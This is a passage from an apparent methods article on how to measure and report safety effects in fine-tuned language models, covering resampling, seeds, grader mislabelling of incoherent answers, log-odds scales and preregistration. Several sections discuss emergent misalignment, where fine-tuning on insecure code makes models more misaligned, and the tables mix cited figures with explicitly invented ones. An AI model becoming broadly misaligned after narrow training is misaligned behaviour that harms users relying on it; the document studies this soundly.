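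### Prompts and training runs

The intervals in the table would be too narrow if the responses weren't independent. Suppose the 400 responses in each cell came from 40 prompts with ten responses each, and responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3. Each rate would then be only as precise as one from about 108 independent responses. The developer should resample whole prompts to calculate the intervals, keeping each prompt's responses from before and after training together. The table should include the number of prompts as well as the number of responses, and indicate whether the log-odds shift comes from pooled rates or is an average over prompts, because pooling shrinks the shift.

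A results table should give each training run its own row. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. The insecure training made two of the 12 models significantly more misaligned than their controls with one seed and five with the other, so a study with a single seed could have reported either number.

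If all runs start from the same model, they share one baseline count, so the table should print it only once. The interval for the average effect should then reflect both the differences between runs and the number of responses.

### Which responses count

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, give the best reason to report the denominator in detail. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks, then asked them harmful questions. Some tasks required very short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and models trained on these began to give very short answers to the harmful questions too. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and the grader, Llama Guard, labelled the reply unsafe.

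In one of the Qwen models, the share of responses labelled harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that in such cases the grader mislabels a loss of capability as a loss of safety.

Removing incoherent responses prevents this mistake but changes the denominator. Suppose that 100 of the 400 responses to new prompts after training in the running example were incoherent, and the eight harmful ones were all coherent:

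| Treatment of the 100 incoherent responses | Harmful after training | Log-odds shift on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The developer counts them as harmless | 8 of 400 (2.0%) | −1.69 |
| The developer removes them | 8 of 300 (2.7%) | −1.40 |
| The grader labels half of them harmful | 58 of 400 (14.5%) | +0.42 |

Removing the incoherent responses almost eliminates the difference from the familiar prompts, where the shift was −1.39. If the grader mislabels half of the incoherent responses, training seems to have made the model more harmful. Readers who know how many responses were incoherent can check how much the result depends on them.

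The number of responses removed as incoherent can differ greatly between models. In EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent responses by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by 0.9 points in Gemma-4-31B. They also exclude responses that the grader can't score reliably, and report them separately.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside a safety rate. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and a high value can indicate incoherence. They also argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model performs its intended task, which makes the safety result more likely to describe a model that somebody would use.

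The behaviour also needs a precise definition. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Llama model on general instructions, the share of harmful responses fell between the first and last passes through the data, but the share that complied with the request rose. Both can happen because a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing or giving dangerous help. Results also depended on the questions. After training on school mathematics, a larger Llama model was less harmful than the original on one set of questions and more harmful on another.

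Some claims need stricter filtering than others. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post from January 2026, describes graders that counted irrelevant fiction and database queries as misaligned. A researcher behind the original work on emergent misalignment replied that reporting 15% instead of 5% matters less when the question is whether the effect exists. But researchers who claim that one model is more affected than another need to check that the difference doesn't come from such irrelevant responses.

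### Poor and sound wording

The next table rewrites four common claims. The numbers in the first row come from the running example, and the rest are invented.

| Poor wording | Sound wording |
|---|---|
| "The training generalised weakly." | "Training prevented 80 harmful responses per 1,000 requests on new prompts, compared with 300 on familiar ones. In log-odds, we found no clear difference between the effects." |
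| "Larger models are more susceptible." | "Among our six models, the rate rose by more percentage points in the larger ones. In 11 of the 15 pairs, the larger model's rise was larger on every scale." |
| "Training had no effect." | "Harmful responses went from 4 of 400 to 8 of 400. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.7 to +2.7 percentage points, and we can't rule out a sixfold increase in the odds." |
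| "The effect grew during training." | "The rate was 1% at the start, 10% halfway through and 40% at the end. The second half of training added more percentage points than the first (30 against 9) but a smaller log-odds shift (1.79 against 2.40)." |

Schreiber and Goldstein graded responses from 0 to 10 for alignment and subtracted each insecure-code model's average from that of its secure-code control. This gap tended to be larger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o. But each model has its own control score, so rescaling the scores before subtracting could change which gaps are largest. Their rank correlation of 0.65 has the same problem, because it depends on the order of the gaps. Readers would need all 13 pairs of scores to run the nesting test.

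Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size in their eight models. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation, which comes mainly from models with more than 200 billion parameters, because the largest of the eight has 70 billion. A sound claim would therefore give the range of model sizes as well as whether the effect was measured in probability or log-odds.

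Schreiber and Goldstein also report that misalignment emerges late in training, but whether it does depends on how we measure progress. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint before a significant gap appeared was at step 8 of 40 with both seeds. That is early by step count, but the model had already acquired at least 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code.

They treat a checkpoint as safe if its gap is not statistically significant. With more responses per checkpoint, a smaller gap would be significant, so misalignment might seem to begin earlier. An interval for the gap at step 8 would show how much misalignment the data can rule out.

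Researchers who want to claim that training had no meaningful effect should decide beforehand how large a change they would ignore. This limit also depends on the scale. A limit of three percentage points allows a rise from 50% to 53%, but it also allows a rise from 1% to 4%, which multiplies the odds by about four.

"The effect grew" can also mean that the total effect since the start of training has grown. This is true on every scale if the rate is higher at the end than it was halfway through, because both totals are measured from the same baseline.

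### Does reporting several scales invite selective reporting?

A researcher who calculates an effect on several scales can emphasise whichever gives the most attractive result. Small choices in analysis can produce almost any conclusion. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether an initial number biases a model's later estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and treatment of outliers. Across these combinations, the measured bias ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

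A researcher who reports only one scale can still calculate both and publish the better result. In the running example, the paper would then report either weak or strong generalisation, and readers wouldn't know that the other conclusion was possible. If the table includes both results, readers can see that the researcher had a choice.

Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data, limits that choice further. Vaccaro defends it even for experiments that take seconds and cost a dollar, where some economists doubt its value, because low costs make it easier to search for a favourable result. Searching by changing the scale is easier still, since it requires no new data.

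The plan has to be specific. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a template in which researchers state the main outcome as a formula over valid responses, define "valid", and explain how they will handle the rest. For the running example, the formula would be the percentage-point difference on new prompts minus the difference on familiar prompts, with every coherent response in the denominator.

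Researchers can also write the wording in advance. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models report about themselves, recorded the expected direction and size of every headline result before scoring its test data, along with replacement text in case a result failed. Nine of the 13 results came out as specified.

A developer who chose log-odds might need to change the plan after finding no harmful responses in one cell. Vaccaro suggests stating in the plan what to do in such cases. For example, if a pilot yields fewer than ten harmful responses before training, the developer will collect more before running the comparison.

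Under a strict rule in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of the software around a language model, any recorded deviation from the plan makes every claim "descriptive only". A researcher who switches scales after seeing the results could follow the same rule, while still reporting the result on the original scale.

A dishonest researcher could also run the experiment first and preregister it afterwards. To guard against this, Thomas and colleagues propose that studies using language models to label data preregister the analysis and then run it on the next suitable model released. In their own test, seven combinations of prompts and settings had produced a false result on an existing model, and six of them did not on the next one. A fine-tuning study could do something similar with new training runs and prompts written after registration.

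New data offer less protection against a flattering choice of scale, because the same scale can flatter the results of later experiments too. A developer who wants safety training to seem general can predict that falls from low baseline rates will look larger in log-odds than in percentage points. The developer could preregister log-odds, report the result honestly and replicate it with new seeds. A reader who suspects this can ask whether log-odds suit the purpose of the claim and recalculate the comparison from the printed rates.
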